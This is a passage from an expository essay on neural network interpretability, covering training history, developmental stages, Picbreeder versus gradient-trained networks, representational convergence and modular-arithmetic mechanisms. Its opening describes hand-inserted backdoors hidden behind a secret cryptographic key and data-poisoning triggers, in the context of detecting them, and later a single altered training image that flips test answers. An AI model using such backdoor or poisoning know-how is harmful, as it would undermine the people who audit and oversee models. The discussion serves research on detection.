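The argument from search effort applies only to what a search has found. Someone who edits a network's weights by hand can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random 128-bit key, and the network contains a cryptographic check that recognises the key without revealing it. Inserting the backdoor takes very little computation, because whoever inserts it already knows the key. Anyone else would have to search through about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion guesses per second.

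Such a network has a good, short explanation, consisting of the key and a description of the check, so Christiano's first bet still holds. His second bet fails for anyone who has only the weights, because finding the explanation is vastly harder than creating the behaviour was.

The problem goes beyond secret keys, because most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that, in the worst case, analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. ARC therefore proposes watching the weights form and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that estimators will need a record of training if the network was learned, or of how the weights were chosen if an adversary designed it.

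ARC hopes to keep up with a search as it runs, and does not promise to explain arbitrary weights it is given. Its plan therefore does not claim that every hard search problem is easy. One commenter on Christiano's essay called the plan a bet on P = NP, and Christiano replied that the two are not really related.

If an attacker plants a backdoor by adding examples with the trigger to the training data, the training record contains the trigger, and an explaining program might detect what the network learns from it. If someone alters the weights after training and keeps no record, or downloads the network in finished form, the program has no record to work from. Matolcsi imagines an honest company that only refines a base model it trained before ARC's method was ready, so nobody could follow that training from the beginning. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new base model from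 scratch.

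## The case for explaining the training process instead of the trained system

ARC wants to follow training so that a program can explain the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording would explain the training instead of the finished network, at least until someone finds a better way to describe the network. Other researchers study training because they think many parts of a network make sense only to someone who knows how they arose.

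### What a recipe can and cannot answer

A training recipe consists of an architecture (the units and their possible connections), an objective (the quantity that training should reduce), a learning rule (how each step changes the weights) and data. According to Lillicrap and Kording, short equations and a few pages of code convey everything except the data. A listener who heard the contents and label of every training image read out would still not understand the collection as a whole.

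They expect the same division in brains. What an animal learns from the world is probably incompressible, but the genome limits how complicated its anatomy and learning rules can be. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain "learns to work". Researchers who map its wiring would focus on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuits, which genes probably specify, and less on each neuron's exact connections, which probably depend on experience. Those who switch neurons on and off with light would target the signals that drive learning.

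Blake Richards and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, developed this advice into a research programme in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). They proposed describing brain circuits by their objectives, learning rules and architectures, and treating the responses of individual neurons as a consequence of these three. A neuroscientist can test a proposed recipe by training an artificial network with it and comparing the network with brain recordings. *Beyond the reducing valve* describes a version of the programme that also varies the training data. It cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. A good match therefore does not identify the brain's recipe. Engineers don't have this problem with artificial networks because they wrote the recipe.

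A training recipe is most useful to someone who wants a different system. Suppose an image classifier was trained mostly on daytime photographs and fails at night. Anyone who knows the recipe can suggest adding night photographs and training again, while someone who has only the weights would not know what to change. But the recipe isn't enough to work out whether the classifier will recognise the cat in tonight's photograph, or which features of the picture will determine the result. Running the network shows whether it recognises the cat, but not which features it relied on. Similarly, a company may know how to make its chatbot refuse dangerous requests more often without knowing whether it will refuse a particular one.

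### Parts with a past

Training history can explain why the two-weight network from the first section ends up with particular weights. With inputs of 1 and 2 and a correct output of 5, training that starts from weights of 1 and 1 approaches weights of 1.4 and 1.8, because every step increases the second weight twice as much as the first. Weights of 1 and 2 would fit the example just as well, so the task alone doesn't explain the result. If training started from weights of 2 and 1, it would approach 2.2 and 1.4. Both trained networks output 5 for the training example, but for inputs of 1 and 1, the first outputs 3.2 and the second 3.6.

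In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the AI researcher Naomi Saphra argues that examining a finished network while ignoring how it developed can mislead, because it is easy to invent a purpose for whatever one finds. She gives the example of Europeans who believed for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest. Only the evolution of the cuckoo's behaviour makes it clear that the bird is being tricked.

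Removing a part of a network may not show what role it plays, because the removal puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Saphra takes several other possibilities from evolution. A part may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a mere side effect of training. It may have been a precondition for something that developed later, as sensitivity to light was for the eye, or it may have held back a competing part.

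Saphra faced this problem in her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that behaved differently on new data. The researchers suspected that each run had become trapped in one region of the possible weights, but one cluster could have consisted of slow runs that would eventually join the other. In snapshots saved during training, models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

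Saphra asks researchers to repeat their analysis on several snapshots from training, which takes little extra work. She accepts that some claims need no history. People knew that hearts pump blood long before Darwin, and a finished network is enough to show that a neuron responds to a particular property. She also notes that watching training cannot establish causes without experiments.

### Suppressing a feature in BERT

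Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. BERT has components called attention heads, which let it use information from other words when it processes a word. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. When the missing word is "nests", for example, one head may focus on the adjective "ugly" and another on the verb "builds".

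This specialisation appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Shortly afterwards, the models improved on a grammar test, in which they had to give a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to "These patients do respect himself". To find out whether the first change caused the second, the researchers changed the objective:

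new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ suppresses the specialisation and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs for each setting. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

| Specialised attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
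| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppression throughout training lowered the grammar score, but the models still did better than chance, so they learned some grammar in another way. Because the penalty stayed on until the end of training, the low score does not show whether the models needed the specialised heads to learn grammar or only to use it.

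The runs where the researchers lifted the penalty are better evidence about the effect of training history. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the specialisation appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps, though this advantage had gone by 300,000. After much longer suppression, specialisation never rose suddenly. By then the models had adopted a different strategy, which emerged at around 6,000 steps and seems to rely more on the meaning of distant words. The models were worst when the penalty ended while this strategy was emerging. How a model turned out therefore depended on when a feature could develop, at least within the period the researchers tested.

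Chen and colleagues also compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. The strength of the specialisation did not correlate with the grammar score, so someone who had only these models might have concluded that the specialisation was irrelevant. Interventions during training revealed the connection, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have suppressed something closely associated with the specialised heads instead of the heads themselves.

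### Stages of development

Researchers who do not know in advance which feature to watch need a more general way to notice changes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to the λ in the BERT experiment). It describes how quickly the set of good weights near the current ones shrinks as the standard rises. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then, apart from a logarithmic factor,

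V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

In the two-weight network, every pair of weights on a certain line has zero loss. The pairs with a loss of at most ε form a strip along that line, and the strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. A second training example could determine both weights. The pairs with a loss of at most ε would then form a small ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. A low λ means that the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss.

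The theory behind the measure explains why learning might happen in stages. It concerns Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights according to how well they fit the data. After n examples, most of the probability lies near the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 100. The first has the advantage until n reaches about 100,000, after which the second does. It is unclear how far the theory applies to gradient descent, which is not Bayesian inference.

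The researchers trained a small language model with about 3 million weights and estimated λ throughout. Brief plateaus in the curve divided training into five stages. The model learned which words tend to follow each other in the first stage and common phrases in the second. Models in earlier experiments also fit simple patterns first. Heads that look at the previous word formed in the third stage. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again, formed in the fourth.

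A second model, with about 50,000 weights, received example pairs of numbers and had to continue the pattern. It first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kinds of pattern common in training. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Their language model lacked some standard components, and the coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has not reached.

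Such work is now called developmental interpretability, and one question listed in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is which stages come before a given mechanism forms. The work is still uncommon. *LensLapse* (2026), which presents a web tool for inspecting a model's predictions at many points in its training, notes that existing tools almost exclusively analyse trained models. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses statistical tests for sudden changes to find when a model begins to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) examines how the properties of a text, such as its share of common nouns, relate to the geometry of a model's internal states. These relations formed relatively early in training and then persisted. For one of the two model families, however, the earliest snapshot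 came after 210 billion tokens, too late to show how the relations began.

Training can also pass through a stage that is not visible in the finished model. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how models complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each training run. After 2,000 steps, the version with 160 million weights favoured the right name in only 32 per cent of cases, worse than chance, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Later in training, it almost always chose correctly.

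At the low point, a group of attention heads copied the repeated name. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the model shifted towards the right answer. Another head, which lowers the probability of the repeated name in the finished model, barely attended to that name at this stage. Putting the finished version of this head into the early model produced 35 to 68 per cent of the total improvement that training would bring, depending on the model's size.

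Scrambling the model's internal state at the second "John" improved its answers at the low point early in training but ruined them at the end. An account of the finished mechanism would therefore be wrong about the early model. But explaining how the finished model picks a name doesn't require knowing about the early dip, so this result supports the historical view less strongly than the BERT experiment does.

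### Is training itself opaque?

Stein and Raidl object that people do not understand training either. Researchers can record every weight at every step, but they often cannot predict even the general effect of changing the training recipe. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. They suspect that some of the opacity cannot be eliminated, because removing these properties would change how networks learn.

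The first is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl's example from nature is a model of population growth in which a generation of size x is followed by one of size 4x(1 − x). After ten generations, starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead to about 0.53 and 1.00. For neural networks, they think the distribution of the starting weights matters more than the exact values. In one experiment with tanh networks, two distributions of the same type led to test errors up to 12 percentage points apart. If the starting weights are too large, many units end up on the flat parts of the tanh curve, where their output hardly reacts to changes and their weights barely move.

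People can also calculate why one parameter kept the network from learning. In a ReLU network with n inputs per unit, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by n/2 times the variance of the weights. If the weights have a variance of 1/n, the signal's variance halves at every layer and falls to a billionth after 30 layers. With a variance of 2/n, it stays the same. Kaiming He and colleagues derived this rule in the 2015 paper that reports the failure, and engineers have used it ever since.

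Feedback is the second property. How a weight changes depends on the slope of the loss, which depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. A network that multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another illustrates this. For an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, the slope for the first weight is

2 × (w1w2 − 1) × w2

so the push on each weight depends on the other. Stein and Raidl argue that feedback of this kind makes it very hard to derive a useful formula for the path of the weights in a realistic network. Researchers then have to rely on experiments, with all the usual problems, such as vague concepts and tests that favour the result the researchers want.

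A system with feedback can still follow a simple law. In this network, if the steps are very small, the difference between the squares of the two weights never changes. Weights that start at 0.1 and 0.2 must therefore end at about 0.99 and 1.01, which we can calculate without tracing their path. Stein and Raidl similarly concede that equations can describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall without following any individual hunt. They suggest that finding the right level of detail may also help with networks.

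The third property is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In one experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. How well it did on new images depended on whether it began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and on when it switched to more varied shapes. In another case, a change to one training image, too small for people to see, reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

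Nobody could have foreseen that reversal by looking at the image. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who ran the experiment in 2017, designed the altered training image by calculating how small changes to it would shift the network's answers. They retrained only the network's last layer, so the calculation was far easier than it would be for a whole language model. Still, the experiment shows that a program can predict an effect that people cannot see.

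The objection is therefore strong against predicting exact weights or particular answers without running the training, but weaker against general claims about how training proceeds. Dahiya and Blondin found the early dip in all nine further runs they examined of the smallest model, each with a different seed, data order or set of starting weights. Chen and colleagues also saw the sudden specialisation in BERT in all three runs where they did not intervene on it, each with a different seed. However, neither set of runs varied the architecture or the source of the data. Stein and Raidl know of no study that has tested whether an explanation of training still holds when the data change, and for most behaviours that matter to users, nobody has a rule like the one for starting weights.

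### How researchers arrived at the recipes

Even a training recipe that engineers can write down in full may contain choices that nobody derived from theory. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) compares the field to an evolving population. The algorithms in each year's conference papers vary, inherit traits from earlier algorithms, and differ in how many later papers copy them. For example, the ReLU activation function spread while tanh became rarer.

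On this view, a network learns both from its training data and from the record of what worked for earlier researchers, which has shaped the recipe. No learning method is better than all others on every conceivable problem, so a successful recipe has to suit the problems that people actually set. Teney and colleagues searched for activation functions for image classification and arrived at ones almost identical to ReLU, which suggests that researchers had found something useful by keeping what worked.

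Kaznatcheev and Kording distinguish how a trait works from why it exists. Caffeine keeps people awake because it resembles a molecule that acts on brain cells, but this does not explain why a coffee plant makes it. The plant evolved caffeine as a defence against insects, whose brain chemistry partly resembles ours. A trait of a learning algorithm may also have spread for reasons other than the quality of the finished networks. They list the transformer, the architecture of most language models, among the innovations that made it easier to combine parts of the process. The transformer made it easier to combine the design of a network with the need to divide the work among many processors.

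Other innovations made trial and error easier. When Kording built networks in 2002, he had to write separate code for the loss and its gradient, and any mismatch between them could ruin the model. Twenty years later, Kaznatcheev had to write only the code for the loss, because software computed the gradient. Researchers could then try a new objective without redoing the calculus, so a random idea was more likely to produce a network that worked.

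The comparison with biological evolution is imperfect because researchers choose their variations with a purpose, whereas mutations are random. Kaznatcheev and Kording reply that an organism's development gives even random mutations non-random effects. They also admit that their account is qualitative and that they do not know exactly what one generation of algorithms inherits from the last. Published papers and code could help answer that question, and rejected papers would be even more informative because they record the variants that selection removed.

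## Whether a system's history shapes its internal structure

Chen and colleagues' BERT models, trained with and without a penalty, differed in their grammar scores, so a behavioural test could distinguish them. If systems that behave identically can still differ inside because of how they arose, behaviour is a poor guide to mechanism. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website bred one over many generations, and the other was trained with SGD to copy the first one's picture.

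### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network draws a picture one pixel at a time. It receives the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and it outputs a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Running the network on every position produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's complete output, not just one sample.

The bred network comes from Picbreeder, a site that opened in 2008. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The software copied the parents' networks with random changes, which could alter a weight, add a connection or insert a new unit. It then displayed the next 15 pictures. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue breeding from it. The networks started very small and grew over the generations. Nobody set a target, and the skull's ancestors include many pictures that look nothing like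 a skull.

The bred network has irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same calculation. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the colour of every pixel in a 256 × 256 image of the bred network's skull. The two networks produce skulls that look the same.

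Because the network's inputs are positions, one can also draw an image of any unit inside it by colouring each position according to how strongly the unit responds there. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units show the outline of the skull, and others show the eyes, nose or mouth. There are only 24 distinct patterns, and the remaining units just pass these on to later layers. The trained network's units show irregular, finely detailed patches that look little like a skull, and the left and right halves of the image do not match until the final output.

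Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning and usually breaks its symmetry.

They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts handle one concept, such as one calculation for the left half of the skull and another for the right. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. In a unified factored representation, a single mechanism handles each regularity, and independent features stay separate. A bred network that draws an apple comes close to this ideal. One of its weights swings the stem without changing the rest of the image. In the trained copy, a weight that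 changes the apple's size also changes its stem.

Two networks with different internal structures can produce the same picture but behave differently when someone edits them or trains them further. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

A person can summarise the bred network in a few sentences, but the same summary would be false of the trained network, even though both compute the same function.

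### How far the comparison can be trusted

Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with the apple and a butterfly. The contrast remained when they used ReLU throughout instead of a mixture of activation functions.

The trained network might still be orderly in a way that single units do not reveal, just as rotating the axes can give a simple shape complicated coordinates. To check this, the researchers recombined the units of each layer into principal components, the directions in which their activity varies most. The patterns became slightly more orderly, but remained far less orderly than the bred network's. Changing many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes, still produced meaningful variations in the bred network and meaningless distortions in the trained one.

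The study covers only three pictures, and the researchers judged order by eye. The choice of pictures also favours the bred networks. Each picture came from a tidy network, so a tidy solution was certain to exist. Nobody knows whether one exists for an ordinary photograph.

The two procedures also differ in several other ways. In Picbreeder, people chose the parents, the networks started small and grew, and there was no fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues put most weight on the order of discovery. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, long before the skull, and later pictures built on it. But people tend to like symmetry, so it may be there because they selected for it. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of growing network but made existing Picbreeder pictures the fixed goal, with no people involved. The resulting networks had considerably more units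 and connections than the originals. This suggests that growth from a small network is not enough to prevent fracture, although size is only indirect evidence of fracture.

Breeding may also have selected directly for orderly networks. Every generation on Picbreeder consists of altered copies, so a network whose picture is ruined when a weight changes has few attractive offspring. SGD never tests how the picture would respond to such changes. If this explains the difference, also training networks to preserve their pictures when weights change should reduce it.

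### Changing the training or the wiring

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried adding a demand for regularity. Two of them had also worked on the original study. In one version, a second network takes the pattern of each unit across the whole picture, squeezes it through a bottleneck of two numbers, and tries to reconstruct it. The main network then trains on

loss = error in the picture + λ × error in the reconstruction

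where λ sets the strength of the demand. A regular pattern is easier to reconstruct than a patchwork, so training now favours regular units. On the butterfly, ordinary training again produced a patchwork. The extra term produced more symmetric units, though not from every random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Gradient descent with a fixed goal can therefore reach a more orderly solution without human breeders or a growing network.

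The same method sped up learning in arithmetic. Small transformers learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, from half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such models often memorise the training problems and only much later learn to solve new ones, which is called grokking. The median run needed 98,000 steps to solve 99 per cent of the new problems with weight decay alone, and 8,000 with the fastest version of the extra term. These counts do not include training the second network. In some versions, a second network with fixed random weights also helped, so part of the benefit may come from any constraint that forces the activity into a few dimensions.

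In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a Picbreeder network's sparse wiring, randomised its adjustable weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many units became symmetric, but training never recovered the original solution. Kumar and colleagues had tried SGD on the skull network's original wiring, before converting it to layers, and all three attempts failed to reproduce the picture. The benefit of the wiring therefore depends on how researchers set up the training.

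In another experiment, Do and colleagues started from a densely connected network. They repeatedly removed units whose patterns nearly duplicated those of other units in the same layer, and retrained what was left. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units more orderly. They scored the results by altering each remaining weight and using an AI model that can interpret images to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero at the same number of weights, while the new method scored above zero on all three pictures. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed from picture to picture.

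The pruning experiment involved no breeding, so some of this order can arise without a Picbreeder-like history. But the order disappeared when a single network had to draw three different pictures. Kumar and colleagues had speculated that training on many skulls might lead a network to discover their common symmetry. This result does not settle whether it would, because three unrelated pictures have less in common than many skulls.

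The role of human taste is also unresolved. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors. The models often published dozens of near-copies, and people's pictures were generally more varied and refined. The study compared the pictures and their family trees but did not examine the networks' internal structure, so it does not show whether networks bred by AI are as orderly as those bred by people.

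### Thompson's evolved chip

An older experiment raises the same question about what a process requires. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a real chip with cells that software can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of even the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure times far longer than its cells' reaction times.

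Thompson specified each candidate with a string of 1,800 bits. He began with 50 random strings, loaded each into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best candidate passed unchanged into the next generation, and the rest were mutated and recombined offspring. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

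Only about half of the cells had any path of connections to the output. Thompson then tested which cells he could hold at a constant value without affecting performance, and found that all but 32 could be. Some of those 32 had no path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely impaired performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A complete wiring diagram therefore leaves out part of the mechanism. Trained networks do not have this problem, because their weights and code specify the whole calculation.

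The circuit also depended on where it ran. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He suspected that the circuit would fail on a different chip of the same type, but he did not test that in this experiment.

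The temperature results suggest why the circuit was so specialised. During evolution, the chip's temperature varied over a range of about 10°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 23.5°C and 43°C, which were outside the range, the output began to flicker. The circuit had thus evolved to tolerate the variation that candidates encountered. But every candidate ran on the same cells, so selection did not penalise circuits that relied on those cells' peculiarities. Tech Briefs describes a similar effect in simulations for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A logic gate that evolved at 27°C worked poorly at 180°C, and further evolution at the higher temperature largely repaired it.

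Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. This would keep the evolutionary procedure but add a demand for robustness, which would help to separate the two explanations. The available evidence favours the lack of that demand as the explanation. A more robust circuit might still be hard to understand, but Alon's argument that few designs tolerate noise gives some reason to hope otherwise, as do the experiments that produced modules by changing goals or penalising wiring.

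### Fracture in language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. Their earliest example is GPT-3, from 2020. It added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence.

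These models are now old, and such failures were always ambiguous evidence about internal structure. Replacing every other word can make a sentence ungrammatical, so GPT-4o may have had a single mechanism for replacing words, but its tendency to write grammatically overrode it. Correct answers are just as ambiguous, because the trained skull network gets every pixel right.

Evidence about newer models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which rewording prompts without changing their meaning reduced GPT-5's success at following instructions by 18.3 per cent. They also cite several findings that models represent colours, counting and the days of the week in regular geometric patterns. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of topics with little, but they have not tested this.

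*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports a more direct test, using artificial sequences generated by several independent processes. A transformer could track these processes jointly or separately. In one case, joint tracking needed 242 dimensions and separate tracking needed 10. Five independent parts with three states each would give the same numbers. The probabilities of their 3^5 = 243 combinations must add up to 1, which leaves 242 free values, while five separate lists of three probabilities have two free values each, or 10 in total. The paper concludes that transformers learn the separate, factored form. This counts against the idea that gradient descent always entangles independent things, though real text rarely divides into independent parts so cleanly.

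### Do separately trained networks converge?

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recounts that networks with different starting weights often develop similar features. This suggests that small accidents of history do not strongly shape a network's internal structure. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that representations become more alike as networks grow, even between networks trained on images and those trained on text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to.

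The strength of the evidence depends on how one measures similarity. One method gives two networks the same inputs and, for each input, lists the ten others that each network represents most similarly to it. If the two lists for a picture of a dog share four entries, the overlap is 0.4. Another method, centred kernel alignment, measures the similarity between every pair of inputs in each network and compares the results across the two networks.

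Chance can inflate the second measure, centred kernel alignment. Suppose two unrelated networks each respond to 100 inputs with 1,000 random numbers per input. Within each network, every input is then about equally unlike every other, so the two patterns of similarity look alike, and the standard formula gives about 0.9 out of 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore limits the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that, after a correction for chance, the overlap between neighbours still grows with model size, but the growth in centred kernel alignment largely disappears. Larger models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but there is much less evidence that their overall arrangements match.

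Shared architecture also makes networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an alignment score between them of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, although chance may have inflated the score for untrained models. The remaining similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model computes an answer.

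Shared data may explain much of the rest. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. This suggests that the models had mainly learned which words occur together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

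These findings are compatible with the Picbreeder comparison. Most of the networks in convergence studies come from gradient descent on overlapping data, so their similarity is little evidence of what a very different process would produce. *From Plato to Aristotle* examined thousands of training runs of simplified models and concluded that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity recur reliably across runs. The similarity measures also compare only how networks arrange their inputs, and networks can calculate the same arrangement in different ways. The two skull networks, for example, would match almost perfectly at the output. A researcher who finds related concepts close together in one model can reasonably look for the same pattern in another, but has to check separately whether the same mechanism produces it.

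## How compact the mechanisms found in trained networks are

Researchers have traced mechanisms in networks with as few as ten weights and in commercial language models. The best evidence that training can produce a compact mechanism comes from a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 weights to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible problems. The network memorised these first, and learned to solve the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data.

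The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as people add hours on a clock. On one of its circles, each number is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, past the previous one. Leaving out complete turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the position of 17.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to add angles with a formula from trigonometry:

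cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 50 and 80, this gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 is only 3.2° away on this circle and scores 0.998. The network separates such near-ties by using five circles with different step sizes and adding the scores. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score 1.4.

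The explanation therefore consists of a short formula and ten numbers, which are the five step sizes and the strength of each circle. It accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores (113 for each problem). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the formula's, the loss on new problems fell. Removing the five step sizes from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The weights that turn the last layer's activity into scores also consist almost entirely of the sines and cosines the formula requires.

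The mechanism was this clean only at the end of training. The circles formed while the network still relied on memorised answers, which weight decay later removed. Before then, an explanation of the network would have been longer because it would have had to cover both the circles and the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network did not go on to solve new problems.

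*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method in a very different kind of network. An image generator trained on pictures of numbers also combined periodic features with trigonometric formulas.

### A different method for the same problem

Training does not always lead to the method that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used Nanda's method, which they call the Clock. It needs multiplication, which the attention mechanism can supply. A variant with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

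The Pizza method also puts the numbers on a circle, but it uses the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The network can identify the line using absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

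The method fails when the inputs are opposite on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. It got 32.8 per cent of the answers right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

The comparison also shows that fit, a common measure of success, can be high even when a formula describes the wrong mechanism. After Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75 per cent. Nanda and colleagues had stronger evidence than a good fit, because they also found the parts of their formula in the weights.

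Other networks used more complicated methods, or ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could change which method it used, so a short explanation of one network may be wrong for a very similar one. Even a network with a compact mechanism can contain parts that contribute little to its answers. The Pizza network had three such circles besides its main ones, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that these had compensated for the main circles' weaknesses early in training.

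### Thousands of rules for arithmetic

Language models do arithmetic too, though nobody trains them only for that. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of them, concentrating on Meta's Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. They gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =". The model receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input has no separate digits to line up as a child would.

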